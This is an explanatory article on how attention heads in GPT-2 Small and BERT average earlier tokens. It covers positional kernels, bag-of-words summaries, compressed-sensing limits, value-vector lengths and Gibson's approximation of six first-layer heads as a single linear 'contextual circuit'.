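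Nothing in GPT-2's design guarantees this, because the model learns a separate embedding for each position and has no built-in measure of distance. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) partly explains it. The paper also analyzes the scores in GPT-2 Small's first layer, splitting each into six terms. Four terms match the current token or its position with the earlier token or its position. The other two come from a constant that GPT-2 adds to every query; one depends only on the earlier token and the other only on its position.

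The last of these terms rises almost linearly along the text. Since a head in GPT-2 can't attend to later tokens, the nearest earlier tokens get the highest scores. The softmax exponentiates the scores, so this term makes the weights decay roughly exponentially with distance. For example, if the score rises by 0.02 per position, the weight falls by a factor of 2.7 for every 50 tokens further back. The term that matches position with position is wavy but also favours nearby tokens, and its waves almost disappear after the softmax.

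The six terms may also explain why the kernel hardly depends on the current token. Of the three terms that involve the earlier token's position, only one also involves the current token, and Kamoda and colleagues found that removing it changes the attention weights relatively little. They show this for heads 1 and 7, which aren't broad, but it agrees with what Gibson saw across the layer.

The first and last positions are exceptions. The first position's embedding has unusually large variance, so LayerNorm shrinks everything there, including a negative score that would otherwise keep attention away. The first token can therefore become an attention sink. In longer contexts, nearby tokens can score higher than the first token, so how much the sink interferes with averaging depends on the head and the length of the text.

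The wavy term in head 0 is flat at the 1,024th position. Kamoda and colleagues suspect that this position was never properly trained, because GPT-2 has no 1,025th token to predict. A head's scores are flat before it learns any preference, so the flatness here isn't evidence of what averaging is for.

### The twelve heads of the first layer

Before the paper, Gibson had sorted the twelve first-layer heads of GPT-2 Small by their kernels and their preferences for particular tokens, in a blog post:

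| Heads | Positional kernel | What they attend to |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 6, 8, 9, 10 | Slowly decaying, over roughly 50 tokens | Most of the recent text |
| 3, 4, 7 | Local, about the last 5 tokens | Parts of short word sequences |
| 1, 5 | Slowly decaying (1), close to uniform (5) | Earlier copies of the current token |
| 11 | Close to uniform | Unexplained |

The six heads in the first row are broad. If "roughly 50 tokens" means the weight falls by a factor of 2.7 over that distance, the last 50 tokens hold 63% of the kernel's weight and the last 150 hold 95%. A head like this summarises the last paragraph or so and gives very little weight to the page before it. BERT's sentence-wide head, by contrast, weights the first and last words of its sentence about equally.

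Heads 1 and 5 show that a broad kernel is not enough to keep attention spread out. Kamoda and colleagues found that the term matching token with token in head 1 ranges from −47 to 127 and is highest when the two tokens are identical. Dividing 127 by 8 still leaves a score of almost 16, which gives a content factor of about 8 million. Their attempt to predict the attention weights from position alone failed for head 1 because of its high scores for identical tokens, but it worked well for head 7, which has a local kernel.

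Unlike the broad heads, head 7 helps with detokenization, the process in which early layers put split words back together. GPT-2 receives "Sapiens" as two tokens, "sap" and "iens". When the current token is "iens", heads 4 and 7 both score "sap" highest out of more than 50,000 tokens. For "Jackson", head 7 gives high scores to "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". A local kernel is useful for this because the other half of a word is usually right next to the current token, and averaging over 50 tokens would dilute it.

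But the line between the two groups isn't sharp. Kamoda and colleagues measured how well each head's token matching picks out pairs of tokens that often occur next to each other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Head 7 scored highest at 0.88, followed by the unexplained head 11 at 0.81. Heads 6 and 0, two of the broad ones, were next at 0.79 and 0.73, ahead of heads 4 and 3 at 0.69 and 0.63.

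Heads 6 and 0 may still be broad, because the measure depends only on which pairs score higher, and a tiny preference can produce a perfect ranking. The result does suggest that their averages give more weight to words that often come just before the current one. For head 11, the result is a clue to what it does, though a head that rebuilt words would surely need a more local kernel.

Some of the other broad heads also have preferences. Head 10 favours copies of the current token but attends fairly evenly to everything else, while head 9 attends fairly evenly to all tokens. Gibson first described head 6 as favouring keywords and head 8 as favouring stop words (common words like "the" and "of"), but his paper describes heads 0, 6 and 8 as all emphasising stop words to varying degrees. Under either description, these heads output an average that gives some kinds of words more weight.

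Beyond the first layer, the split is harder because each position's vector already contains information from other tokens. Gibson estimated kernels there by averaging the keys at each position over about 500 texts to roughly cancel out the content. In GPT-2 Small, the second layer has more slowly decaying and uniform kernels, and the third and fourth have many local ones. He treats these kernels as rules of thumb. According to *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026), researchers studying models' internal mechanisms have yet to systematically separate position from word content and measure what position contributes to predictions in each layer.

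### Other ways of encoding position

Gibson's approximation is necessary only because GPT-2 adds position embeddings to the residual stream, where LayerNorm mixes them with the tokens. Google's T5 models instead add to each attention score a learned number that depends on the distance between the two tokens. ALiBi subtracts a penalty proportional to the distance, with a slope fixed in advance. In both cases the positional kernel is the softmax of these distance terms, and the split into kernel and content factor is exact. An ALiBi head with a slope of 0.02 would have the same exponential decay that GPT-2's broad heads learned.

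Singh (2023) described T5 in a similar way two years before Gibson's paper. *Analyzing Transformer Dynamics as Movement through Embedding Space* describes attention as gathering similar tokens from selected locations and summing them, and calls the result a "Position Weighted Bag of Words". Singh uses "position kernel" for the raw numbers that T5 adds to the attention scores. Gibson, who credits both Singh and Clark and colleagues, uses the term for the softmax of those numbers.

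Singh's examples from Flan-T5-XL, a larger T5 model trained to follow instructions, show that learned kernels don't have to decay smoothly. One head in the encoder, the part of T5 where tokens can attend in both directions, favours a band of tokens to the left of the current one and suppresses the current token and everything to its right. A head in the decoder, which generates text, favours the current token and tokens far back but suppresses a band between them.

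A single head that sums word vectors loses their order, as Singh also concludes. Singh goes too far in inferring from this that a transformer has no mechanism for learning sequential patterns, because a local head can first add information about the previous word to each token's vector, and a broad head in a later layer can then average those vectors.

A model can also have no position encoding. The kernel is then uniform over the tokens a head can attend to, but if the head can't attend to later tokens, its output can still reveal the current position. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) attributes this to the softmax denominator, which gains one term at each position. For instance, a head that attends evenly gives the first token a weight of 1/10 at position 10 and 1/100 at position 100. If that token has a distinctive value vector, a later layer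 could estimate the position from the vector's weight in the average.

Rotary position embeddings (RoPE) are harder to fit into this picture. They group the components of queries and keys into pairs and rotate each pair by an angle proportional to its position. One pair contributes

|q| |k| cos(θ(i − j) + φ)

to the dot product, where |q| and |k| are the lengths of the query and key within that pair, θ is the rotation per position, and φ is the angle between them before rotation. The tokens determine φ, so position and content sit inside the same cosine and don't separate into two factors.

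The fastest pair turns by one radian, about 57 degrees, per position. If a token's key points the same way as the query, this pair raises its score at distances 0 and 6 but lowers it at distance 3. The effects are reversed for a token with the opposite key. A head that relied on this pair would therefore attend more to one token at some distances and to the other token at different distances. Gibson gives the example of a head that detects duplicates at even positions and does something else at odd ones. In a preliminary look at Pythia, a family of models with rotary embeddings, he couldn't rule out behaviour like this.

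Rotary embeddings still allow broad attention. In a head with 64 rotated components, the slowest pair turns by only about 8 degrees over 1,000 tokens, so if a head relies on the slow pairs, its attention scores can be largely independent of distance. Pythia makes this even easier because it rotates only a quarter of the components and applies no positional rotation to the rest.

Rotary embeddings are now the dominant choice in open-source models, as *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* notes. Recent models such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2 also have no constant in the query, according to Kamoda and colleagues, so they lack the term that gives GPT-2's kernels their steady slope. These models may still have heads that average their recent context, as GPT-2 does, but researchers can't find those heads by applying Gibson's formula unchanged.

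## What the averaged vector keeps and what it loses

A head that gives each of n tokens the same attention weight, 1/n, outputs the plain average of their value vectors. In the first layer, a value vector depends only on the token and its position. Leaving out position and LayerNorm for now, every "dog" in a text has the same value vector, so the sum over tokens becomes a sum over words:

o = (1/n) Σ_j W_V e(t_j) = (1/n) Σ_w c_w W_V e(w) = (1/n) A c

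Here t_j is the token at position j, e(w) is the embedding of word w, and c_w is the number of times w occurs. The vector c lists these counts for the whole vocabulary, and the matrix A has one column, W_V e(w), for each word. After training, A is the same for every text, and only c and the text's length n change. The head's output is therefore the text's bag of words, c, multiplied by A and divided by n.

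In a toy vocabulary, "dog" has the value vector (3, 0), "bites" has (0, 3) and "man" has (3, 6). The three vectors in "dog bites man" add up to (6, 9), so the head outputs their average, (2, 3). "Man bites dog" has the same word counts, so its output is the same. "Dog bites dog" has different counts, and its output is (2, 1).

Dividing by n also discards the number of words and keeps only their proportions. Writing "dog bites man" twice in a row doubles every count, but the output is still (2, 3).

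Replacing one word changes the output by the difference between the old and new value vectors divided by n, the number of tokens, whatever the other words are. In a 128-token text, the change is less than 1% of that difference.

### Word order

Adding position embeddings doesn't separate the two sentences. Each position contributes its own vector to the average, whichever word is there:

o = (1/n) A c + (1/n) Σ_j W_V p_j

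The second term depends only on the length of the text. If the three positions contribute (0.3, 0), (0, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.3) to the sum, both sentences have the output (2.2, 3.2). The position term can reveal how many tokens the head averaged, but not which word came first.

LayerNorm makes the average depend slightly on word order because it divides each position's vector by its own standard deviation, which depends on the token and the position together. If this made every value vector 2% longer in third place, the toy outputs (without the position term) would be (2.02, 3.04) for "dog bites man" and (2.02, 3.00) for "man bites dog". A later neuron could in principle detect the 0.04 gap, but replacing almost any word in the sentence would change the output far more. In GPT-2, the effect is usually small except at the first position, where LayerNorm shrinks the token's contribution, so if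 "dog bites man" opens a text, the average contains less of "dog" than of "man".

GPT-2's broad heads also keep some information about word order. Their weights decay with distance, so each head produces a bag of words in which recent words count for more. If the weight falls by a factor of 2.7 over 50 tokens, "man" gets about 4% more weight than "dog" in "dog bites man", and about 4% less in "man bites dog". That difference is tiny, but over a hundred words it becomes large enough to tell whether a text moves from religion to astronomy or the reverse.

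The model as a whole may still retain the word order that the averaged vector loses, because the vectors at the individual positions remain in the residual stream, where other heads can use them.

### Thousands of words in 64 numbers

The counts cover a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens in BERT and more than 50,000 in GPT-2, but a head's output has only 64 numbers. The matrix A therefore maps many different bags to the same output. If the toy vocabulary also contains "vet", with the value vector (2, 3), "vet vet vet" has the same output as "dog bites man".

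Several heads together can hold more information than one. GPT-2 Small's six broad first-layer heads output 384 numbers in total, and because their positional kernels are similar, they summarize roughly the same stretch of text. But they add their output to a 768-dimensional residual stream that also holds the current token, its position and the output of the other six heads.

With unlimited precision, a single number could hold a whole bag of words, so the number of dimensions doesn't by itself set a strict limit on what the vector can keep. If three words had the values 1, 1,000 and 1,000,000, a sum of 2,001,003 would mean three of the first word, one of the second and two of the third. The same scheme for BERT's vocabulary would need a number with about 90,000 digits, and no neuron could extract a count from the middle of it with a weighted sum. The vector's usefulness therefore depends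 on how much of the bag later layers can extract from it.

Counts are easier to recover than the size of the vocabulary suggests, because a 128-token segment contains at most 128 different tokens, so at least 29,872 of BERT's 30,000 counts are zero. Compressed sensing is the branch of mathematics that studies how to recover a list of mostly zeros from a few weighted sums of its entries. *A Compressed Sensing View of Unsupervised Text Embeddings, Bag-of-n-Grams, and LSTMs* (Arora, Khodak and colleagues, 2018) applies it to sums of word vectors, written as a matrix times the word counts, as in the derivation above.

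The standard guarantee holds for random word vectors, for instance with every entry drawn as plus or minus the same number. Among all lists of counts that would give the observed sum, one picks the list whose entries have the smallest total size. This recovers the true counts with overwhelming probability if the number of dimensions is at least a constant times

k log(N/k)

where k is the number of distinct words in the text and N is the size of the vocabulary. For BERT's vocabulary, the expression is about 66 for 8 distinct words, 320 for 50 and 750 for 140. The constant is left open, so these figures only indicate the scale. They suggest that one head's 64 numbers could identify the words of a short phrase but not those of a paragraph, while 768 dimensions might be enough for a paragraph if they held nothing else. The size of the vocabulary matters much less. Doubling it adds only about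 0.7 per distinct word.

Trained word vectors don't meet the conditions of this guarantee, because words with similar meanings have similar vectors. Arora and colleagues nevertheless found that trained vectors work better than random ones on real text. They added up the word vectors of each film review or sentence from a review, then tried to recover the words from the sum. Vectors trained on Amazon product reviews needed only half as many dimensions as random ones for near-perfect recovery. On random lists of words, however, the trained vectors did worse.

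Arora and colleagues explain that, since counts can't be negative, the method can recover a bag exactly if some flat surface passes through the vectors of all the words in the text, with the origin and every other word's vector on one side of it. (The vectors also have to be in general position, meaning that none line up by coincidence.) In the toy example, no straight line passes through "dog", "bites" and "man", and "vet" lies inside the triangle they form, so recovery fails. Words that occur together tend to have nearby vectors, which makes them easier to separate from the rest of the vocabulary. Arora and colleagues confirmed that real documents meet the condition more often with trained vectors than with random ones, but they leave a rigorous explanation to later work.

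Under this condition, the method can't reliably recover a paragraph with more than 64 distinct words from one head's output, because a flat surface in 64 dimensions can pass through at most 64 vectors in general position. The method also solves an optimisation problem for every text, which takes far more computation than an MLP neuron does. Arora and colleagues tried a faster method that picks out words one at a time, but it often worked poorly with trained vectors.

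Exact counts may be even harder for a network to extract. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) trained small transformers to count tokens in sequences of 50 to 200, with vocabularies of 16 to 512 tokens and embeddings of 16, 32 or 64 dimensions. The errors grew with the vocabulary, and once it was large enough relative to the embedding dimension, the models did no better than guessing the average count. Vocabulary size may matter more here than in compressed sensing, which assumes that most counts are zero. A sequence of 200 tokens can contain a large part of such a small vocabulary, so that assumption needn't hold.

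A model doesn't need to recover the words to classify a text, though. For random vectors, Arora and colleagues prove that a linear classifier trained on the sums does almost as well as the best linear classifier on the counts themselves. The gap shrinks as the number of dimensions grows, and longer documents need more dimensions. They also tested trained vectors with 1,600 dimensions on standard classification tasks. In three of these, the percentages of correct answers were:

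| Task | Word counts | Sum of word vectors | Counts, with word pairs | Sum, with word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative (IMDB) | 88.3 | 89.2 | 90.0 | 89.4 |
| Review sentences, positive or negative (SST) | 80.7 | 84.6 | 80.9 | 85.5 |
| Types of question (TREC) | 86.8 | 85.2 | 90.0 | 89.6 |

The sums beat the counts in the first two tasks, probably because the vectors carry over information about each word from the Amazon reviews. The last two columns add information about which words are next to each other, which improves the results on questions by 3 to 4 percentage points but mostly makes little difference to the sentiment tasks. So how much a model loses by averaging depends on the task, and it loses little if it only has to judge a long review.

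Arora and colleagues didn't study attention heads, and their vectors have 25 times as many dimensions as a head's output. A neuron that uses only one head's summary has 64 weights, which determine the scores of all 30,000 words, so it can't set each word's score independently. Words with similar value vectors must get similar scores, which is useful for grouping "orbit" with "telescope" but not for telling "colour" from "color".

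### Length, content and order in averaged word vectors

In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) tested what a classifier can extract from an average of word vectors. They trained word vectors of 100 to 1,000 dimensions on a million Wikipedia sentences and averaged them over each sentence. They trained small neural networks on 150,000 sentences, each to answer one of three questions from the average, and tested them on another 25,000. For comparison, they did the same with the output of an LSTM, a network that processes a sentence word by word, so its output can depend on word order.

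In the first test, the classifier predicted which of eight ranges a sentence's length fell into, from 5–8 words to 34–70. With averages, it was right 45% to 65% of the time, compared with 20% for always choosing the most common range. This surprised Adi and colleagues, because averaging divides by the number of words.

The explanation is that averages of more words are shorter vectors. If the word vectors have mean μ and the average squared distance from it is s², then the expected squared length of an average of n independent word vectors is

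|μ|² + s²/n

If μ is close to zero, the average vector's length falls in proportion to 1/√n, so a 20-word average is about half as long as a 5-word average. When Adi and colleagues replaced every word with a random one from the dictionary, the classifier's accuracy fell only slightly. This means the classifier mostly relied on the vector's length rather than on words typical of long sentences.

The same formula explains why averages are useful for identifying the kind of text. Differences between individual words largely cancel, but anything the words have in common remains. Suppose that, along some direction, words in texts about astronomy average 0.2 and words in other texts average 0, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. A single word provides almost no evidence of which kind of text it came from. An average of 100 independent words has a standard deviation of only 0.1, and the difference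 of 0.2 is twice that. Words in a real passage aren't independent, since a writer who uses "comet" once will probably use it again, so the gain is smaller.

In the second test, which concerned content, the classifier received the sentence's average and the vector of one word, and had to decide whether the word was in the sentence. The word was present half the time, and the averages did far better than chance. With 100 or 300 dimensions, they also beat the LSTM by a wide margin. Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as sentences got longer, as expected if each word's share of the average shrinks. It also fell for averages with more than 300 dimensions, which is harder to explain because extra dimensions should leave more room for the words.

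In the word-order test, the classifier received the average and the vectors of two words from the sentence, and had to decide which word came first. It was right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, even though an average doesn't depend on order.

The classifier's success at guessing which of two words came first was mostly due to the words themselves. When Adi and colleagues removed the averaged vector and gave the classifier only the two words, accuracy fell by about 3 percentage points. Some words usually come early in a sentence and others late, so a classifier can often guess the order without any information about the sentence.

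The remaining 3 points don't require the average to encode order either. The other words in a sentence can make one order more likely. For example, if a sentence contains "man", "dog", "was", "bitten" and "by", then "man" probably comes before "dog". When Adi and colleagues shuffled the words of each sentence, accuracy at predicting order from averages dropped to chance, while the results for length and content stayed the same. The LSTM reached 91% at order on normal sentences with 1,000 dimensions, and still did well on shuffled ones.

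These results show what information is available, but not that a language model uses it. The classifiers also had a hidden layer, so they could extract more than a single neuron can. The shuffling experiment suggests that when a classifier predicts word order from a broad head's output, some of its accuracy may come from typical English word order rather than from order information the head preserved.

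### Value vectors of different lengths

Equal attention weights don't give words equal influence, since a word with a longer value vector changes the average more. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured this in BERT-base. They write a head's output as

y_i = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j)

where f(x_j) is what the head would add to the residual stream if it attended only to position j. It is the value vector after the output matrix W_O. They take the length of α_ij f(x_j), the attention weight times the length of the vector, as the contribution of token j.

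These measurements used the Wikipedia segments from Clark and colleagues' study. In an average head, the length of f(x) typically varied from 0.78 to 1.22 times the mean. Even in the head with the least variation, the longest vector was about 4.6 times as long as the shortest.

Common words tend to have shorter vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words from most to least frequent and found a rank correlation of 0.75 with the average length of f(x) across all heads. Attention weights had almost no correlation with frequency (0.06), though this rose to 0.28 when special tokens, full stops and commas were excluded. So BERT reduces the influence of words like "the" mainly through shorter vectors rather than lower attention weights.

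If a broad head gives common words shorter vectors, it would partly filter them out of the average. Suppose a head attends equally to ten tokens, of which six are common words with vectors of length 0.8 and four are rarer words with vectors of length 1.2. The common words get 60% of the attention, but their vector lengths add up to 4.8, the same as for the rarer words. Programmers similarly often delete or down-weight common words before classifying texts by topic. But Kobayashi and colleagues averaged over all 144 heads, so their correlation doesn't show that broad heads in particular do this.

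For first-layer heads, the derivation still holds when the columns of the matrix A differ in length. A is fixed, so the output is still linear in the word counts, though words with longer columns contribute more to it. Unequal attention weights are harder to handle because each weight depends on the other words through the softmax denominator.

When a head attends strongly to SEP, the vector it copies tends to be short. The rank correlation between attention weight and vector length is −0.69 for SEP, −0.34 for CLS, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and close to zero for other tokens. Once Kobayashi and colleagues took vector length into account, they found that SEP contributed little, even in layers where it receives most of the attention. This supports Clark and colleagues' view that attending to SEP is a way for a head to do nothing. The short vectors also help explain why Clark and colleagues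 found such small gradients for SEP.

Like attention weight, a vector's length is an imperfect measure of its influence. An MLP neuron responds to one direction in the residual stream, and a long vector at right angles to that direction has no effect on the neuron. Long vectors can also cancel each other, or have a large component that is the same for every word and so carries no information about which words are present.

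### Averages in later layers

The derivation holds only in the first layer. From the second layer on, the vector at "bites" can also contain information about "dog" or "man", so an even average is no longer a bag of words.

One might expect order to survive as soon as a head in the first layer has copied the previous word to each position. That alone isn't enough. If the vector at position j becomes e(t_j) + M e(t_{j−1}), where M is a fixed matrix, the average over the text is

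(1/n) Σ_j e(t_j) + (1/n) M Σ_j e(t_{j−1})

The second sum is also a bag of words, containing every word in the first except the last. For "dog bites man" it contains "dog" and "bites", and for "man bites dog" it contains "man" and "bites". The two averages differ only because the sentences end in different words. In a long text, shuffling all the words except the last would not change either sum.

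An MLP neuron between the two heads can solve this because it is nonlinear. Suppose a neuron becomes active at "bites" only if the previous word is "dog". It then adds its own vector to the residual stream in "dog bites man" but not in "man bites dog". A broad head in the next layer includes that vector in its average. With many such neurons, the head's output would resemble a bag of word pairs, much like the extra information in Arora and colleagues' experiments.

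Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, measured how quickly BERT mixes its tokens. They took the gradient of each head's output with respect to earlier vectors in the network. The size of the gradient shows how strongly a small change in one of those vectors affects the output. They scaled these sizes to add up to one, like attention weights, and compared them with the actual attention weights on 1,800 examples of 6 to 64 tokens.

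For the vectors that go directly into a head, the attention weights and the scaled gradients agreed closely, with a correlation above 0.85 for 90% of the heads. Pascual and colleagues see this as evidence that the method works, but the agreement largely follows from how a head computes its output. If the attention weights stay fixed, the gradient of Σ_j α_ij W_V x_j with respect to x_j is α_ij W_V. Since W_V is the same for every token, the scaled gradients equal the attention weights exactly.

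After four layers, the correlation between attention and each original input word's share of the gradient was below 0.5 for most heads. In the last four layers, the median correlation was below 0.25. A head in these layers can attend to "telescope" while its output depends on many other words in the text.

Pascual and colleagues found that, especially after the fourth layer, the influence of the input words is spread much more evenly over the text than the attention weights are. Even a head that attends to a single position in the tenth layer may therefore copy a mixture of many words. In the first layer, a head that attends to one token copies information about that token only.

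Some heads in the lower layers attend only within a block of text between separators. Up to the fourth layer, the gradients of these heads with respect to the input words showed the same block pattern. This suggests that BERT first combines words mainly within each sentence or paragraph and mixes the two passages later, which fits Vig's observation of a first-layer head that averages a single sentence. An average in the second or third layer may therefore still describe one passage rather than the whole input.

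Pascual and colleagues' account of SEP is closer to Vig's than to Clark and colleagues'. They argue that BERT stores general context at SEP, because the outputs of middle-layer heads that attend to SEP depend on words from the whole text. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vectors from SEP contribute little. Both findings can be true, because the scaled gradients show where a head's information comes from but not how much of it there is. A head could copy a very short vector from SEP that still depends on every word in the text. Kobayashi and colleagues criticise gradient methods in general for ignoring the size of the vectors. Their measurements are the stronger evidence on whether SEP delivers a useful summary to the other words, and they suggest that it delivers little.

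If a head averages more value vectors than it has dimensions, different sets of attention weights can produce exactly the same output. This shortage of dimensions, which also makes word counts hard to recover, is why Pascual and colleagues limited their texts to 64 tokens. Clark and colleagues measured attention entropy in segments of up to 128 tokens. At that length, a head with visibly uneven attention could output the same vector as a head that attends evenly.

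## When a head's output is close to a linear summary

A plain average is a linear summary, because each token adds its own term to it whatever the other tokens are. The broad heads in GPT-2 Small don't average this evenly. For a given position and current token, a head's weight on token j depends on its positional kernel K and the tokens' content factors c:

α_j ≈ K_j c_j / D,  where D = Σ_l K_l c_l

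A head's output can still be a linear summary when its content factors are unequal. If a head gives "of" twice the usual weight, we can double the value vector of "of" and treat the head as giving it the usual weight. The obstacle to linearity is D, the softmax denominator divided by its positional part, which is the same for every text. Every token in the context contributes to D, so replacing one word changes the weights of all the others.

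If D were the same for every text, the output would be a linear summary, since each term K_j c_j v_j / D would depend only on its own token and position. Gibson argues that for some heads D is nearly constant, at least within one kind of text.

### The variance of the denominator

The kernel weights add up to one, so D is a weighted average of the content factors in the context. Gibson models the earlier tokens as independent draws from one distribution, for instance the word frequencies of news articles. The variance of a sum of independent terms is the sum of their variances, and multiplying a term by K_j multiplies its variance by K_j². Therefore

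Var(D) = Var(c) Σ_j K_j²

The sum covers the tokens before the current one. The current token is fixed, so it adds no variance.

If the kernel is even over m tokens, each weight is 1/m and the squares add up to 1/m. The standard deviation of D, relative to its mean, is then that of a single content factor divided by √m. For a content factor whose standard deviation is half its mean, different kernels give:

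| Kernel | Sum of squared weights | Relative variation of D |
|---|---|---|
| Even over 5 tokens | 0.20 | 22% |
| Even over 50 tokens | 0.02 | 7% |
| Falling by a factor of 2.7 every 50 tokens | 0.01 | 5% |
| Even over 500 tokens | 0.002 | 2% |

The third kernel resembles those of GPT-2 Small's broad heads. Its long tail makes it as stable as an even average over 100 tokens.

D depends on the tokens' content factors as well as the kernel's width. If every token had the same content factor, D would be constant even for a head that looks at only two tokens. But if a head has very strong preferences, even a broad kernel can't keep D stable. In head 1, which looks for earlier copies of the current token, a copy can have a content factor of about 8 million. Suppose each copy has that factor, other tokens have a factor of 1, copies make up 1% of the text, and the kernel weights 50 tokens equally.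 About 60% of the time, the window contains no copy and D is 1. Otherwise, D is at least 160,000.

Gibson also uses two standard inequalities to bound the chance that D is far from its mean. Chebyshev's inequality requires only the variance. For the kernel spread evenly over 50 tokens, it gives at most a 12.5% chance that D differs from its mean by 20% or more. Hoeffding's inequality uses the range of the content factors instead. If they all lie between 0.5 and 1.5 times their mean, the bound falls to about 4%. This figure includes a factor of 2 that the two-sided inequality requires and Gibson's formula omits. But if the content factors range from 0 to 3 times their mean, Hoeffding's bound exceeds 100% and is useless. A single rare token with a large content factor can widen the range that much, and Gibson concedes that such bounds can be loose.

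Boursier and Boyer (2025), in *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, prove a related result for attention in general. They also assume independent tokens, and they ignore position, which amounts to a uniform kernel. As the number of tokens L grows, the head's output approaches a fixed limit, and the expected squared error shrinks at least as fast as

ln(L) / L^(a/σ²)

up to a constant factor. Here σ measures how widely the token vectors vary, and a depends on the head's matrices and the number of dimensions. The guaranteed rate can be slow. If a were 1, halving this expression would take about twice as many tokens when σ is 1 and about sixteen times as many when σ is 2, ignoring the logarithm.

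The exponential in the softmax makes Boursier and Boyer's proof difficult because it can turn a moderately high score into a very large weight. They treat such cases separately, using the fact that a head's output is a weighted average of value vectors and so can't be longer than the longest of them. In the broad heads of GPT-2 Small, content factors vary much less, so a single token rarely dominates.

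"Linear" in their title means something different from "linear" in "linear summary". In their main example, where the tokens follow a normal distribution, the limit is a constant plus a linear function of the vector at the attending position. Gibson keeps that position's token fixed and asks how the output depends on the rest of the text. The theorem therefore supports the idea that sums over many tokens stabilize, but it doesn't show that GPT-2's heads compute a linear summary.

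### Denominators in GPT-2 Small

Gibson computed D for the six broad heads of the first layer (0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10) to see whether the denominators are stable in practice. He put the token " the" at each position he measured and left the earlier text unchanged. Each head's query is then the same in every text, so any difference in D comes from the context.

In a few texts, the denominator D remained moderately stable from one position to the next. Gibson then compared 1,000 texts from OpenWebText at position 512, the middle of GPT-2's context window. Each head's denominators clustered around a central value, more tightly for some heads than for others. He saw similar clustering at other positions.

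The variance formula implies that D stays close to the average content factor for its own kind of text, but it doesn't alone predict that different texts will agree, since a sermon and a star catalogue could have different averages. The averages will be similar if a word's content factor has little to do with its topic. The same few dozen stop words also make up a large part of almost any English prose, which brings the averages closer together.

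Heads 0, 6 and 8 varied the most. All six heads have similar kernels, so the difference must come mainly from the content factors. Gibson attributes the difference to these heads' emphasis on stop words, whose density differs a lot between texts. Programming texts, which have an unusual density of stop words, were outliers in heads 6 and 8. In the plots of single texts, a piece of Java code also stood apart, most clearly in head 2.

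A broader kernel can't fix this. For example, suppose a head gives stop words a content factor of 2 and all other tokens a factor of 1. In prose where half the tokens are stop words, D averages 1.5. In code with only 10% stop words, it averages 1.1, which is 27% lower. Random variation within the prose is much smaller, about 5% for a kernel that weights 50 tokens equally. Averaging over more tokens would reduce this random variation but not the gap between prose and code.

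The paper shows the spread in plots but doesn't summarize it with a number. Before the paper, Gibson had estimated that, for prose with a typical share of keywords, treating D as constant would cause an error of at most about 25% in heads such as 6 and 8, and much less in the others. Around the same time, he plotted the denominators of heads 3, 4 and 7, which have local kernels and strong preferences for particular tokens. These denominators varied widely between positions, as the variance formula predicts.

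### One sum for six heads

Gibson uses this stability to combine the six heads into what he calls the contextual circuit, a formula for what they jointly add to the input of an MLP neuron. Let u_h(t) be the amount that head h would add if it attended only to token t. It is the value vector of t, multiplied by the head's output matrix and the neuron's weights and rescaled by LayerNorm. The exact contribution of the six heads is the sum, over heads and tokens, of the attention weight times this amount. Gibson simplifies it with six replacements:

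| Exact quantity | Replacement | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | Kernel times content factor, divided by D | Moves only about 5% of the attention to the wrong tokens |
| Value vector of a token at its own position | Value vector the same token would have at the current position | Most attention goes to nearby positions, where the position embeddings are similar |
| LayerNorm scale before the MLP | A constant for each position and current token | Varies little once those two are fixed |
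| Six positional kernels | One median kernel | The heads average over similar stretches of text |
| Denominators of the text in question | Denominators from a calibration text | They cluster around a central value |
| Any current token and position | The token " the" at position 512 | Simplifies the analysis |

What remains is a single sum over the tokens of the context:

Σ_j K_j g(t_j),  where g(t) = Σ_h c_h(t) u_h(t) / D_h

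For a given neuron, g assigns one number to each token in the vocabulary. The neuron's input from the six heads is the average of these numbers, weighted by the shared kernel.

The calibration text is one ordinary text with an average density of stop words. Gibson puts " the" at position 512 and records the denominators of the six heads. The formula uses nothing else from this text. The kernels, content factors and value vectors come from the model's weights.

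In a toy example with two heads, head A weights all tokens equally, so its content factors and its denominator are all 1. Head B gives stop words a factor of 2 and other tokens a factor of 1, as in the earlier example, so its denominator on the calibration text is 1.5.

| Token | Head A: c × u ÷ D | Head B: c × u ÷ D | g (sum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| comet | 1 × 4 ÷ 1 = 4 | 1 × 3 ÷ 1.5 = 2 | 6 |
| of | 1 × (−0.2) ÷ 1 = −0.2 | 2 × (−0.3) ÷ 1.5 = −0.4 | −0.6 |

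In a piece of code where head B's true denominator is 1.1, "comet" should get 3 ÷ 1.1 = 2.7 from this head instead of 2. The value for "of" is too small by the same proportion.

For a single head, a wrong denominator changes the length of the output vector but not its direction, because it rescales every token's term equally. A neuron that compares British with American spellings would still receive the right balance between them, but the signal would be weaker or stronger. Combining several heads can change the direction too, because each head has its own error. In the toy example, the total for "comet" should be 6.7, with 41% from head B, but the formula gives 6, with only a third from head B.

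If heads 0, 6 and 8 all favour stop words, a text with few stop words lowers all three denominators. The formula then makes all three outputs too short, so the errors don't average out across heads. Head 6 would be an exception if it favours keywords, as Gibson first described it.

### The other approximations

The first replacement in the list has a limit on its error. If the approximate attention weights put 5% of the attention on the wrong tokens, the neuron's input from that head changes by at most 5% of the difference between the largest and smallest amounts that single tokens in the text could add. For example, if those amounts range from −5 to 10, the error is at most 0.75. The error is this large when all of the misplaced attention moves from the token with the lowest value to the one with the highest. Gibson gives no comparable limit for the full list of replacements.

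The second replacement relies on the position embeddings changing slowly. In a blog post, *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere* (2025), Gibson shows that their lengths vary only moderately after the first 100 positions. Before the paper, Gibson had also found that the start-of-text token has a large content factor, which raises the denominators for roughly the first 50 tokens. A calibration at position 512 is therefore of little use for the opening lines of a text.

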